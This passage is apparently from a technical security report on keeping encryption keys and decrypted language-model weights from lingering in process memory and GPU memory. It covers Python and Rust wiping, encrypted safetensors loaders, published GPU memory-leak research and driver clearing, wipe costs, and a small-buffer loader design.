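Stored exceptions and forked workers can also keep a key in memory longer than the source code suggests. An exception's traceback refers to the local variables of every function it passed through, including any that hold the key. If a server forks a worker while it holds the key, both processes share the same memory pages at first. When the parent overwrites the key, the kernel gives the parent its own copy of the page, and the worker keeps the old page with the key on it.

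### From the key server's reply to the cipher

Suppose the key service's 600-byte reply from the Rust example arrives in JSON, a text format for structured data, with the data key in base64, an encoding that represents binary data as text. A typical program would handle it like this:

```python
body = response.read()
reply = json.loads(body)
key = base64.b64decode(reply["key"])
cipher = AESGCM(key)
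```

These four lines put the key in eight places:

| Place | Form of the key | When it becomes free for reuse |
|---|---|---|
| The TLS library's receive buffer | Base64 text | When the library reuses or frees the buffer |
| The HTTP reader's buffer | Base64 text | When the program closes the response |
| `body`, a `bytes` object | Base64 text | When the variable goes away |
| The whole reply as a `str`, inside `json.loads` | Base64 text | When `json.loads` returns |
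| `reply["key"]`, a `str` | Base64 text | When `reply` goes away |
| The same text as `bytes`, inside `b64decode` | Base64 text | When `b64decode` returns |
| `key`, a `bytes` object | 32 raw bytes | When nothing refers to it any more |
| The cipher library's key schedule | 240 bytes | When the library frees the cipher |

Five of the eight copies are Python objects, which the program cannot overwrite. Two of those five have no name in the source code. Six of the eight copies hold the key as Base64 text. This gives no protection, since anyone can decode it, but a developer who searches a memory image for the 32 raw bytes will miss those six.

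Slicing adds another copy, because cutting the key out of a longer `bytes` object with `data[100:132]` creates a new object and leaves the original unchanged. Pitrou also warns that converting between `bytes` and `bytearray` copies the data.

### Using an array that the program can overwrite

A `bytearray` holds bytes that the program can change. If the key service sends the 32 raw bytes instead of JSON, the server can read them directly into such an array:

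```python
key = bytearray(32)
view = memoryview(key)
try:
    response.readinto(view)
    decrypt_weights(model, view)
finally:
    view[:] = bytes(32)
```

A `memoryview` gives access to another object's memory without copying it, and slicing the view does not copy the bytes either. The last line writes 32 zeros over the key, even if decryption fails. CPython carries out this assignment while the program runs, and the compiler that built the interpreter could not know that nothing would read the array again, so dead store elimination does not remove the write.

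The program must not change the array's length while it holds the key. Appending to a `bytearray` can move it to a larger block and leave the old one uncleared, as with a growing `Vec` in Rust. Calling `key.clear()` is also unsafe, because it sets the length to zero and frees the memory without overwriting it. Keeping a `memoryview` of the array open prevents both mistakes, because CPython raises an error if the program tries to resize an array while a view of it exists.

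`ctypes.memset` can also write the zeros, by calling the C function on a memory address that the program supplies. For a `bytearray`, this has the same effect as the assignment above but is less safe, because a length that is too large overwrites whatever comes next in memory.

Some programmers also use `ctypes` to overwrite `bytes` objects, which Python otherwise forbids. *Destroying keys and secrets…* (Bullock, 2018) describes a program that examines a similar object with a known value to find where CPython stores the contents, then writes to the same position in the secret object. This depends on the memory layout of one version of one interpreter. Bullock spent a good deal of time on the problem and concluded that there is no reliable way to do this. Even if the layout is right, Python may be using the same immutable object elsewhere, so the write would change it there too.

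Bullock also considered a C extension that would keep the key out of Python altogether. But the key would have to return to Python whenever a program used it, unless someone rewrote the whole cryptographic library in compiled code. Keeping the key out of Python is easier in a model loader, which needs the key only for decryption and can decrypt in the same compiled library.

In the `bytearray` version, the key is in four places instead of eight. The program can wipe one of them, but not the TLS and HTTP buffers or the key schedule.

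### What the cryptography package admits

`AESGCM` in the first example comes from cryptography, a widely used Python encryption package. The package's *Known security limitations* states that it does not clear memory by default, because nothing can clear an immutable object such as `bytes`. The package is therefore, "like almost all software in Python", potentially vulnerable to attackers who can read freed memory. Many of its functions accept a `bytearray` or `memoryview` in place of `bytes`, so callers can wipe their own copy.

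The developers do not consider this a high risk for most users. They rely on the CERT secure coding guidelines, which rate uncleared memory as medium severity, unlikely to be exploited and expensive to fix. That rating is for software in general. In the model server, one exposed key is enough to decrypt a 16 GB file worth far more than a typical password, and the fix takes a few lines of code if the key service can send raw bytes.

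cryptography's *Cobblestone (streaming symmetric encryption)* documents the same pattern in the package's streaming interface. `generate_key()` returns an immutable `bytes` object. `update_into()` writes the encrypted data into a buffer the caller supplies, which avoids allocating a new one for each call, but the documentation describes no equivalent for creating the key.

### Why an encrypted file cannot stay zero-copy

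A language model's weights are stored as tensors, which are arrays of numbers with one or more dimensions. Many models come in safetensors, a file format from the company Hugging Face. A safetensors file begins with a readable header that gives each tensor's name, shape, number type and position. The numbers follow in one continuous block.

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* calls the format "zero-copy". The loader maps the file into the process's address space, so the program can read it like ordinary memory. When the program first accesses a page, the kernel reads it from disk into its file cache, and the program uses that cached page directly. The program never reads tensors it doesn't need.

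An encrypted file needs at least one more copy, because the mapped pages contain encrypted weights. If the loader decrypted them in place through a shared mapping, the kernel would write the plaintext back to the file on disk. With a private mapping, the kernel copies each page at the first write, so the extra copy exists anyway. Some programs decrypt to a temporary file and map that instead, which puts the plaintext in the kernel's file cache, where the program cannot wipe it in place, and possibly on disk.

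The weights then go through several more steps before they reach the GPU. For the 16 GB model, each step can write this much into main memory:

| Step | Contents | Amount written |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped file | Encrypted | 16 GB, in the file cache |
| Buffer of the Rust or C library that decrypts | Plaintext | 16 GB |
| Python object | Plaintext | 16 GB, or none if it shares the library's buffer |
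| Tensor in PyTorch or another framework | Plaintext | Normally none, as it uses the Python object's memory |
| Conversion to another number type | Plaintext | None if the type is already right; 16 GB for another two-byte type |
| Pinned staging buffer | Plaintext | 16 GB, usually in pieces through a much smaller buffer |

Pinned memory is memory that the kernel won't move or swap out, so the GPU can fetch data from it without help from the processor. When a program copies a tensor from ordinary memory to an Nvidia GPU, the driver passes the data through its own pinned buffer. The program can't wipe this buffer, which holds the last piece of the weights until the driver reuses it.

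A program can also allocate pinned memory itself. The developer's announcement *High-performance zero-copy tensor serialization for Inference* describes a loader called Tenso that reads data directly into pinned memory and starts the transfer from there. This removes a copy and gives the program a buffer it can access. However, PyTorch keeps released pinned blocks for reuse, so a program that allocates them through PyTorch has to overwrite them before releasing them.

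Without a type conversion, loading the model writes up to 48 GB of plaintext into main memory: 16 GB each for the library's buffer, the Python object and the staging buffer. Converting to another two-byte type raises this to 64 GB. None of it is needed after the transfer. Much of the data overwrites earlier pieces, so less than this remains afterwards, and the amount depends on how each layer reuses its buffers.

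### Three buffers for one tensor

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured some of these copies. It extends the safetensors format by encrypting each tensor with its own random key, which is stored in the file encrypted under a master key. The header is digitally signed but not encrypted, so software that reads safetensors can still find each tensor, and a program can decrypt the tensors it uses and leave the rest encrypted.

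The paper's threat model assumes that an attacker has the complete file but not the keys. It also assumes that the service that hands out keys can be trusted, and it leaves the protection of that service and of key distribution out of scope. The design is meant to make a stolen file useless. The paper does not claim to protect the memory of the machine that opens the file, and it does not discuss wiping.

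The researchers timed each step for one tensor of about 300 MiB, using AES-256:

| Step | PyTorch | NumPy |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the encrypted data out of the mapped file | 0.185 s | 0.181 s |
| Decrypting it | 0.055 s | 0.055 s |
| Wrapping the result as a Python object or array | 0.168 s | 0.168 s |
| Total | 0.410 s | 0.405 s |

In both frameworks, decryption took about 14% of the time and copying took nearly all the rest. Zhu and colleagues made the copies for compatibility and ease of programming, and they plan to remove redundant buffers. A version with fewer copies would be faster and easier to wipe.

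This one tensor occupied nearly 900 MiB at the peak. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to three buffers of equal size, which hold the data read from disk, the decrypted data, and the copy that Rust passes to Python. Only the last two contain plaintext.

They also loaded whole models. For Qwen3-8B, which has about as many parameters as the model in the running example, the peaks were:

| Framework | Ordinary safetensors file | Encrypted file | Increase |
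|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 15,823 MiB | 46,984 MiB | 197% |
| NumPy | 30,763 MiB | 46,517 MiB | 51% |

Across six models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, memory use increased by an average of 187.6% with PyTorch and 52.2% with NumPy. Both frameworks end up using about three times the size of the model. The percentages differ because, when loading an ordinary file, PyTorch uses the mapped file directly, while NumPy already makes one copy.

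Loading Qwen3-8B with PyTorch took 24.7 seconds from the encrypted file and 0.4 seconds from the ordinary one. The ordinary file must already have been in the kernel's cache, because the test machine's 7,200 rpm hard disk would have needed more than a minute to read it. The relative slowdown would be much smaller if a server started with an empty cache.

### Decrypted tensors in the cache

The prototype decrypts a tensor the first time the program reads it and caches the plaintext for later reads. With PyTorch, the first read of the 300 MiB tensor took 0.458 seconds and the second took 0.193 seconds. The second time is close to the 0.168 seconds that wrapping takes, which suggests that each read made a new Python copy from the cached plaintext. A program that reads the same tensor twice may therefore leave an extra copy in memory.

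Zhu and colleagues next tested the prototype inside Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for running language models. Here the program moved the weights to an accelerator, as a real server would:

| Model | Weights on the accelerator | Peak main memory, ordinary file | Peak main memory, encrypted file | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.3 GiB | 5,416 MiB | 8,877 MiB | 3,462 MiB |
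| Qwen3-14B | 27.6 GiB | 5,769 MiB | 9,341 MiB | 3,573 MiB |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.1 GiB | 6,139 MiB | 9,753 MiB | 3,615 MiB |

The largest model is four times the size of the smallest, yet encryption adds almost the same amount of memory to each, probably because publishers split large models into files of a few gigabytes. The loader opens one file, caches its tensors, moves them to the accelerator and closes the file, which frees the cache before it opens the next file.

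These measurements cannot show how much plaintext was left at the end, because peak memory counts only buffers that exist at the same time. Three buffers at the peak may have left no residue if other data overwrote them soon afterwards. A low peak doesn't prove that memory was clean either. The 61 GiB of Qwen3-32B passed through main memory in plaintext on a test machine with 512 GB, so the kernel could have used different physical pages for each file and left most of the model in free memory. Finding out would require imaging the machine's memory after loading and searching for known weights, as Pridgen and colleagues did for TLS keys in Java.

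A bug in the server mostly can't expose whatever data remains, because the C library returns very large freed blocks to the kernel. Only an image of the whole machine would include those blocks. A cache that the program never releases is worse, because it stays readable inside the process.

### Which buffers the published code wipes

An open-source library, also called CryptoTensors, implements the paper's idea, though its code may differ from the prototype that Zhu and colleagues measured. Its latest release is from 2 March, according to its page on Python's package index (CryptoTensors, 2026). On Python 3.11 or later, the library can pass its decrypted buffer to PyTorch or NumPy without copying it again, which reduces the plaintext copies in the loader from two to one.

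In version 0.2.3, CryptoTensors reads a tensor's encrypted bytes into a new buffer and decrypts them there, so the plaintext replaces the encrypted data. By default it does this in pieces of 2 MiB, several at a time. Two declarations from its Rust code show how differently it treats keys and weights:

```rust
data_key: Zeroizing<Vec<u8>>,      // the key of one tensor
buffer: OnceCell<Arc<Vec<u8>>>,    // the decrypted tensor
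```

The zeroize crate's `Zeroizing` wrapper wipes the key on drop, but Rust frees the tensor's ordinary `Vec` without wiping it. The code treats the loader's other secrets as follows:

| Secret | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Master key, decoded to raw bytes | Wipes it when the file's header is ready |
| Key material from which it decoded the master key | Keeps it for as long as the object for the open file exists |
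| Data key of each tensor | Wipes it when nothing refers to it any more |
| Cipher keys prepared from the master key and data keys | Leaves them to the cryptographic library *ring* |
| Private signing key, needed only for saving | Keeps it in an ordinary `Vec` |
| Decrypted tensors | Keeps them in an ordinary `Vec` |

The master key is the most valuable secret in this table because it unwraps every tensor's data key. The code wipes the decoded key, but anyone who reads the process's memory while the file is open can still find the key material it was decoded from. Closing the file promptly after loading therefore matters more than the wipe.

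Opening the file also unwraps every data key at once, although the library decrypts each tensor only when the program needs it. Qwen3-8B has 399 tensors, so opening a fully encrypted copy puts 399 data keys in memory before the program has read any tensor. Each key decrypts only one tensor, which limits the damage if a bug exposes a single key.

CryptoTensors passes each key to *ring* and keeps the resulting cipher object, which holds the expanded key, for reuse. When Arranz Olmos and colleagues examined *ring* in 2023, it wiped nothing. If that is still true, wiping the data key achieves little, because an attacker can also recover it from the expanded key.

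Keys can also leak into log files. The library hides the data keys when a program prints their container for debugging, but it uses Rust's automatic debug format for the object that holds the private signing key, so printing that object writes out the key in full. This affects the machine that encrypts the model, since a server that only loads the model needs the public key alone.

The server can pass the master key to the library as a base64 string in a Python dictionary, as in the project's first example, but the program cannot wipe that string. The library can instead fetch the key itself from a file or an environment variable. This can keep the key out of Python objects, although an environment variable normally lasts as long as the process.

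When the library shares the decrypted buffer with PyTorch, the tensor and the library's cache use the same memory, so wiping the cache too early would zero weights that are still in use. The library can safely wipe the buffer only after both it and PyTorch have released their references to it. Rust's `Arc` can detect when the last reference is gone, but an ordinary `Vec` inside it then frees its memory without wiping it.

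Splitting a model across several GPUs may multiply the copies of its decrypted weights. The library caches whole tensors, so if four processes each need a quarter of a tensor, each has to decrypt all of it. Main memory would then hold four plaintext copies until the processes close their files.

### Tensorizer and vLLM

Tensorizer, a loader from the cloud company CoreWeave, has its own file format and, like safetensors, can load tensors on demand. CoreWeave's *tensorizer 2.12.1* includes measurements of loading over HTTP. Tensorizer can encrypt weights in chunks of up to 2 MiB, using the XSalsa20-Poly1305 cipher from the libsodium library.

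tensorizer's *Tensor Encryption* explains that it decrypts each chunk in place. The encrypted and decrypted chunks have the same length because the codes that authenticate them are stored elsewhere, so the loader does not need a second buffer. CryptoTensors 0.2.3 works in much the same way. The prototype of Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, kept the encrypted and decrypted data in memory together.

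Tensorizer's decryption reaches 31 GiB per second on about 26 processor cores. At that speed, the 16 GB model takes half a second. The loader can decrypt some chunks while it downloads others. This adds very little time to the download, but the key has to stay in memory until the last chunk arrives.

The documentation does not mention wiping the key or the weights. It says encryption is meant to keep third parties from reading the weights, and that anything beyond this and some basic authentication is out of scope. Its examples read the key from a file into a `bytes` object or take a passphrase from an environment variable as a `str`. Python cannot overwrite either object. The environment variable is the worse choice because the passphrase stays in the process's environment after the program drops the string. On Linux, other processes of the same user can often read it there without exploiting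 a bug.

vLLM, a widely used server for language models, can load Tensorizer files and takes the path of a key file for encrypted ones. Zhu and colleagues also ran their own prototype in vLLM by replacing its safetensors library. Qwen3-8B took 27.1 seconds to load, compared with 1.7 seconds for an ordinary file. The speed at which the model produced text hardly changed, since the weights were already in plaintext on the accelerator.

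In these vLLM runs, encryption raised peak main memory by less than 3% on average. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 11,096 to 11,234 MiB. The loader may still have made as many copies in vLLM as in Transformers. Even with the smallest model, whose weights take up 1.2 GiB, vLLM needed more than 10 GiB of main memory. That peak probably occurs in another phase of the server's startup and hides the smaller peak during loading. An operator who watches only peak memory would therefore see almost no sign of extra plaintext copies of the weights.

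## GPU memory after a model is unloaded

When the model server replaces its 16 GB model with another and keeps running, the old weights stay in GPU memory until something overwrites them. Neither Python nor PyTorch overwrites them when a program unloads a model. Whether anyone can read them later depends on the program, PyTorch and the GPU's driver. The best evidence comes from experiments in which one program tried to read data that another had left in GPU memory.

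### From the last reference to the driver

A PyTorch program usually unloads a model with three lines:

```python
del model
gc.collect()
torch.cuda.empty_cache()
```

The weights then go out of use in four steps:

1. **The last reference goes.** `del model` removes one name for the model, but any other reference keeps its tensors in memory. `gc.collect()` frees objects that only refer to each other.
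2. **PyTorch keeps the memory.** Requests to the driver are slow, so PyTorch has a caching allocator, which marks the block as free but holds on to it. Other processes cannot get the block. The same process can, and a tensor that it creates with `torch.empty`, which sets no initial values, may contain old weights.
3. **`empty_cache()` returns memory to the driver.** PyTorch obtains GPU memory in segments and normally returns a segment only if it contains no live tensor. Large weight matrices often have segments of their own. But if the loader reserved one segment for the whole model and divided it up, a single surviving tensor keeps all 16 GB in the process.
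4. **The driver gives the memory to its next user.** It may clear the memory on release, clear it at the next allocation, or not clear it at all.

If a program overwrites the weights itself, it should do so before step 1, while it can still address them. The overwrite takes a GPU a fraction of a second.

When a process ends, the driver frees its GPU memory without any help from Python or PyTorch, unless other processes share that memory. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (2026) explains that a shared physical allocation remains valid as long as any process still has a mapping or handle to it. If two workers share one copy of the weights, stopping one worker leaves that copy in memory.

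### Stray references to weights

Unloading often fails at step 1. *RKSC* (Sekar, 2026) describes a method for speeding up language models that needs the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn a model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. The software stored a reference to this matrix when it loaded the model, so deleting the model left the matrix on the GPU. For a model with 9 billion parameters, the matrix took up about 1.8 GB, a tenth of the model's size at two bytes per parameter.

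Sekar's fix removes the stored reference, then deletes the model, runs Python's garbage collector three times and calls `empty_cache()`. If the reference remains, the other steps cannot free the matrix, and each further model leaves another one in memory. Sekar was concerned about running out of memory, but a leftover matrix also threatens secrecy because it stays readable inside the process. No driver will clear it while its memory is still allocated.

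Abdallah, Wojciechowska and colleagues (2025), in *From Code Smells to Best Practices*, looked for such mistakes in forum posts about PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras, three common machine learning frameworks. A keyword search found 971 posts, of which 102 described a real leak that somebody had solved. From these they derived 30 bad coding practices for PyTorch and 16 for TensorFlow and Keras. Several can keep weights alive after a program has supposedly unloaded them:

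- Another variable or data structure still refers to the model or one of its tensors.
- A hook, a function that PyTorch calls whenever a layer runs, has stored tensors that nobody removed.
- An object keeps a tensor as an attribute for as long as the object exists.
- An interactive Python session holds on to variables from earlier experiments.
- The programmer assumes that `del` frees memory, although PyTorch's record of the computation still refers to the tensor.

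Many of the other practices concern gradients and intermediate results from training, which a model server does not produce. The study also cannot show how often unloading fails. People ask for help when a program slows down or crashes, so they would probably never post on a forum about a forgotten reference to a few hundred megabytes on an 80 GB GPU.

Operators can use two PyTorch functions to check GPU memory after unloading a model. `torch.cuda.memory_allocated()` reports the memory of live tensors, and `torch.cuda.memory_reserved()` also includes the allocator's cache. If allocated memory does not return to its level before loading, something still refers to part of the model. If only reserved memory stays high, the allocator is keeping freed memory in its cache.

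### Three kinds of GPU memory

What the next user of the GPU can read depends on the kind of memory:

| Kind | Typical size | What it holds of a running model | What remains after unloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global memory | 80 GB on an Nvidia H100 | All the weights | All the weights, until something overwrites them |
| Local memory | 16 to 64 KB for each group of cores | Small pieces of the matrices in use | The last pieces, until another GPU program uses the space |
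| Registers | Up to tens of megabytes in total | Single numbers in use | The last numbers, until another GPU program uses the registers |

"Local memory" here means what it does in OpenCL, a programming framework for GPUs from many vendors. Nvidia's own framework, CUDA, uses "shared memory" for the same thing and "local memory" for something else, usually a part of global memory that holds spilled registers.

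A driver can clear one kind of GPU memory and not another. Global memory matters most for an unloaded model because it is the only kind large enough to hold the model.

### CUDA Leaks: another process's memory in 2013

Operating systems clear main memory before another process gets it, but GPUs gave no such guarantee, as *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) points out. Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013), in *CUDA Leaks*, had already shown what this meant in practice. They tested two Nvidia GPUs, a Tesla C2050 for servers and a GeForce GT 640 for consumers, using only ordinary CUDA programs:

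| Route | Data recovered from another process | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Local memory | All | The other process is still running |
| Global memory | All | The other process has ended, and the reader allocates the same amount |
| Register spills | Part | None, but it worked only on the GeForce |

The leak through register spills exposed global memory that the other process was still using, not the registers themselves.

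The global memory result applies most directly to an unloaded model. One process filled 64 KB arrays and ended. The next process found the old contents intact when it allocated arrays of the same size, but recovered only part of them when it used a different size. The driver evidently had not cleared global memory between the two processes. The same software did clear local memory before a process ended, so finding that one kind of memory is cleared does not show that the other is.

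Di Pietro and colleagues also attacked a program that encrypted text with AES on the GPU. They counted an attempt as successful if it found the whole 4 KB text or some words of the key. On average, 30% of attempts succeeded on the GeForce and 12% on the Tesla.

The experiments recovered only kilobytes of data, but a driver that does not clear memory would also expose large allocations, such as a 16 GB model. The experiments used drivers from 2012, so they are weak evidence of how an Nvidia GPU behaves today.

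### LeftoverLocals: pieces of a running model in 2024

In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) tested 11 devices from seven vendors for data left in local memory. On GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, one process could read what another had written there. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, each run of the reading program obtained about 5.5 MB. A 7-billion-parameter language model runs its layers one after another, so repeated reads during a single query could obtain up to 181 MB.

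This was enough to reconstruct the model's answers to another user almost completely. But the attack assumed a public model, because the attacker identified the model from the leaked data and then used its published weights to work out the answers.

About 80 MB of the data leaked per query was weights. Sorensen and Khlaaf say this is too little to reconstruct the whole computation, because many layers have hundreds of megabytes of weights and inputs. They do not report whether an attacker could collect the rest over many queries. The attacker also has to share the GPU with the model while the model is running. After the server unloads the model, at most the last few megabytes remain in local memory.

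The vendors responded in different ways:

| Vendor | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Apple | Fixed in A17 and M3 processors; a MacBook Air with an M2 still leaked in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | Google found some devices affected; fixed in a driver release of December 2023 |
| AMD | Optional protection, available since May 2024 |
| Nvidia and Arm | Both told the researchers that their devices were not affected |
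| Intel | No reply; tests found only zeros |

CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports, also notes that the tests showed no leak on Nvidia devices. Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest that earlier research may have alerted Nvidia to the problem.

Programmers can also clear local memory at the end of each GPU program. Sorensen and Khlaaf warn that the compiler may delete these writes, as it may delete a `memset` on a CPU. These programs are often deep inside a mathematical library that the model's operator did not write.

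### When AMD's drivers clear memory

AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, last updated in July 2025, describes a mode meant to protect local memory and registers. It stops processes from running on the GPU at the same time and clears registers between them. An administrator has to turn it on. AMD expects the mode to slow down a GPU that several processes share. The slowdown depends on how many processes would otherwise have run in parallel. In *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, AMD offers the same mode as a defense against Whispering Pixels, an attack that reads leftover image data from registers.

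According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, the driver's isolation mode gives processes access to the GPU one at a time. Between jobs, it runs a "cleaner shader", a small GPU program that clears local memory and registers. An open-source AMD driver that Sorensen and Khlaaf examined already cleared local memory in a separate program, but an attacker's program could run just before it. With isolation mode on, no other process can run between a job and the cleaner shader.

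AMD was still extending this protection to older GPUs in 2025. Shanmugam (2025) added a cleaner shader for one older generation in *drm/amdgpu/gfx10* and warned that without it a later workload could read leftover data.

The cleaner shader does not clear global memory, where the model is stored. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* revealed in February 2025 that the Linux drivers did not clear global memory sufficiently, so a malicious process could read data left by another process on the same GPU. AMD lists Linux 6.10 as the first kernel with the fix and released updated Radeon drivers in May 2025. The bulletin does not state whether the fixed driver clears memory on release or at the next allocation.

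According to AMD, this flaw did not affect its Instinct data centre GPUs from the MI100 to the MI300X, and it probably did not affect products that use ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. But the MI300X did need a fix for LeftoverLocals, so a customer who reads only one of the two bulletins could easily draw the wrong conclusion about that GPU.

### When Nvidia's drivers clear memory

Nvidia publishes less about this, so most of the evidence comes from outside the company. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the H100 and its driver, reports that the driver normally clears global memory by sending commands to a copy engine, a part of the GPU that moves data. DragonFly BSD's published copy of Nvidia's open driver code contains this "memory scrubber".

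The driver does this when it frees pages that require clearing, though Gu and colleagues do not say which pages those are. Ending a process also frees its pages, so the same mechanism should apply. But a command to clear memory is weaker evidence than reading the memory afterward and finding it empty.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct observation of this kind. Its attack on an RTX A6000 workstation GPU gives an ordinary program access to all of the GPU's memory, including pages not allocated to any process. After another process had run and freed its memory, the researchers found about 100 pages filled with zeros. This fits the account of a driver that clears memory on release and contradicts the behaviour Di Pietro and colleagues found in 2013. However, the observation was a by-product of an attack on one type of GPU, not a systematic test. The attack could also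 read keys and model weights that were still in use.

For global memory, the evidence in 2026 looks like this:

| Event | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| A program frees memory or ends | Driver sends clearing commands; Lin and colleagues found zeros | Insufficient in older Linux drivers for Radeon; fixed since Linux 6.10 |
| New allocation | Not tested separately | Not stated |
| Reset of the GPU | Patents describe a wipe in confidential mode | Not stated |
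| Change of partition | Not tested | Not stated |

A partition is a part of a GPU that the administrator assigns to one user, and changing it could give memory to another user. AMD's isolation mode works separately for each partition, but it clears only local memory and registers. Lin and colleagues did not study Nvidia's partitioning feature, Multi-Instance GPU.

### What confidential computing mode adds

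On an ordinary server, an administrator of the host can read GPU memory directly over the PCIe bus, which connects the GPU to the rest of the machine. The administrator can therefore read a model's weights while it is loaded, and also after it is unloaded unless the driver has cleared them. Nvidia's confidential computing mode, introduced with the H100 generation, protects a virtual machine and its GPU from the host. It encrypts data on the way to the GPU and blocks the host from the part of GPU memory that holds the data.

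The mode also changes how the driver clears memory. Gu and colleagues traced the process by intercepting the driver's calls:

1. When the driver frees pages, it writes a series of commands to fill them with zeros, splitting large allocations into smaller pieces.
2. It signs the commands with a key that it shares with the GPU.
3. A security processor on the GPU, called SEC2, checks the signature and clears the memory.
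4. SEC2 signals to the driver that it has finished.

The signature prevents the host from altering the commands, but they are not encrypted, so the host can see what the driver clears. The completion signal has no protection, so a hostile host could in principle report that SEC2 has finished when it has not. The driver might then reuse memory that still contains old weights. Gu and colleagues do not demonstrate such a leak. The host would still be unable to read the memory, and the risk would be to programs that share the virtual machine.

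Protecting data from the GPU's next customer depends on a reset. According to Nvidia's patents, SEC2 can start a reset that deletes all session keys and wipes the memory before it becomes visible on the bus. Gu and colleagues could not observe this step directly because the firmware is closed, and they do not report reading the memory after a reset to check that the weights were gone.

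## What can be done about multi-gigabyte weights

The GPU holds the model's weights in plaintext for as long as the server runs, so overwriting helps only after loading, when spare copies remain in main memory, and at unloading. There is less evidence about wiping weights than about wiping keys. It consists mostly of measured write speeds, which can be used to calculate how long overwriting would take, and operators' descriptions of their own systems.

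### The value of an incomplete copy

An attacker who finds half of a 256-bit key still can't feasibly guess the rest, but one complete copy is enough to decrypt everything the key protects. A wipe that clears nine copies of a key and misses the tenth has failed. Weights lose value more gradually as less of the model is recovered. Someone who recovers 4 GB of the 16 GB model can immediately read a quarter of its numbers.

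The value of that quarter depends on which weights it contains. Zhu and colleagues cite research on shrinking models, which suggests that a small fraction of the weights carries most of a model's predictive power. A thief who has nearly all the weights but lacks those few may have a useless model. But many private models are public ones that their owner has trained further. If the owner changed only a few layers, only those layers are secret, and a thief can download the rest. Zhu and colleagues suggest encrypting only such parts. When they encrypted a tenth of Qwen3-8B's tensors, saving the model took about 5% longer.

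An imperfect wipe is more tolerable for weights than for a key, which is safe only if none of it remains in main memory. A forgotten 2 MiB buffer exposes about one part in 7,600 of a 16 GB model, so it is worth reducing the amount of plaintext weights in main memory even if some remains.

Leftover weights in main memory mainly benefit someone who images the machine or steals its memory chips. A snapshot of a virtual machine normally contains its main memory but not its GPU memory, so wiping the weights from main memory can keep the model out of the snapshot.

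### How long a wipe takes

The cost is a simple product:

time = number of copies × size ÷ write speed

A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. At 10 GB/s, overwriting one copy takes 14 seconds and overwriting three takes 42.

Ten gigabytes per second is a realistic figure for ordinary code. *Huge page clearing optimizations*, a set of patches for the Linux kernel, includes tests of several processor instructions in an ordinary program. `REP STOSB` fills a block with one byte value. Non-temporal stores write to memory without filling the caches, and AMD's `CLZERO` zeroes a whole cache line at once. Arora (2025), in *folio_zero_user*, timed the kernel as it supplied a program with 64 GB of zeroed memory in 2 MB pages. Applied to the two models, the measured speeds give:

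| Method | Speed | 16 GB | 140 GB | Three copies of 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per cycle at 3 GHz (calculated) | 3 GB/s | 5.3 s | 47 s | 140 s |
| `REP STOSB`, Intel Ice Lake | 9.4 to 12.4 GB/s | 1.3 to 1.7 s | 11 to 15 s | 34 to 44 s |
| Linux kernel before Arora's patch | 11.8 GB/s | 1.4 s | 12 s | 36 s |
| Linux kernel with Arora's patch | 16.5 GB/s | 1.0 s | 8.5 s | 25 s |
| Non-temporal stores, Intel Ice Lake | 24.5 GB/s | 0.7 s | 5.7 s | 17 s |
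| `CLZERO`, AMD Milan | 45.6 GB/s | 0.4 s | 3.1 s | 9.2 s |

Splitting the overwrite across several threads makes it faster, until memory bandwidth becomes the limit. Overwriting GPU memory is much faster still. An Nvidia H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, so overwriting all 80 GB takes about 24 milliseconds at best.

In the running example, a 1.6-second wipe would add little more than 1% to a two-minute load, so the time it takes is a poor reason to skip it. A bigger obstacle is that the program often has no address for the copies, such as those in the GPU driver's staging buffer or in blocks that a library has already freed.

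### The width of Rust's writes

The slowest row of the table is for a Rust program that wipes a byte buffer with the zeroize crate. blckngm (2022), in *Zeroize performance on u8 arrays*, inspected the compiled code for a 32-byte array and found that the code wrote zeros one byte at a time. The wipe took 7.8 nanoseconds on an AMD Ryzen, or about one cycle per byte. At that rate, wiping 140 GB would take 34 seconds.

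Version 1.9.0 still writes one element at a time, and the compiler is not allowed to merge these volatile writes into wider ones. According to a comment in the source code on docs.rs, the plan is to use a single bulk operation once stable Rust offers it.

Each write therefore covers one element, which is one byte in a buffer of bytes and two bytes in a buffer of 16-bit numbers. If the program passes the same memory to the crate as an array of 64-bit integers, each write covers eight bytes, and a 3 GHz processor could in principle clear 24 GB/s. Calling the C library's `explicit_bzero` is simpler and normally uses wide writes too.

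CryptoTensors' Rust code keeps decrypted tensors in an ordinary `Vec<u8>`. The obvious repair is to wrap that buffer in `Zeroizing`, which would take one line, but at one byte per cycle the wipe would add 5.3 seconds for the 16 GB model. Zhu and colleagues' prototype took 24.7 seconds to load a model of about that size, so loading would take about a fifth longer.

### A loader with one small buffer

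Reducing the plaintext is better than wiping it faster. A loader can pass the whole model through one small buffer:

```c
unsigned char *buf = alloc_pinned(CHUNK);
for (size_t off = 0; off < size; off += CHUNK) {
    size_t n = read_file(file, off, buf, CHUNK);
    decrypt_in_place(cipher, buf, n);
    copy_to_gpu(weights + off, buf, n);
}
memset_explicit(buf, 0, CHUNK);
```

Each piece overwrites the one before it, so main memory never holds more than one piece in plaintext. With a 2 MiB buffer, the final wipe takes about 0.2 milliseconds. Four details decide whether the design works:

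- `copy_to_gpu` has to wait until the transfer has finished. GPU copies often run in the background, and reading the next piece too early would corrupt the weights.
- The last piece may be shorter than the buffer, so the wipe has to cover all of `CHUNK` and not just `n` bytes.
- The buffer must be pinned memory. Otherwise the driver copies each piece through a buffer of its own.
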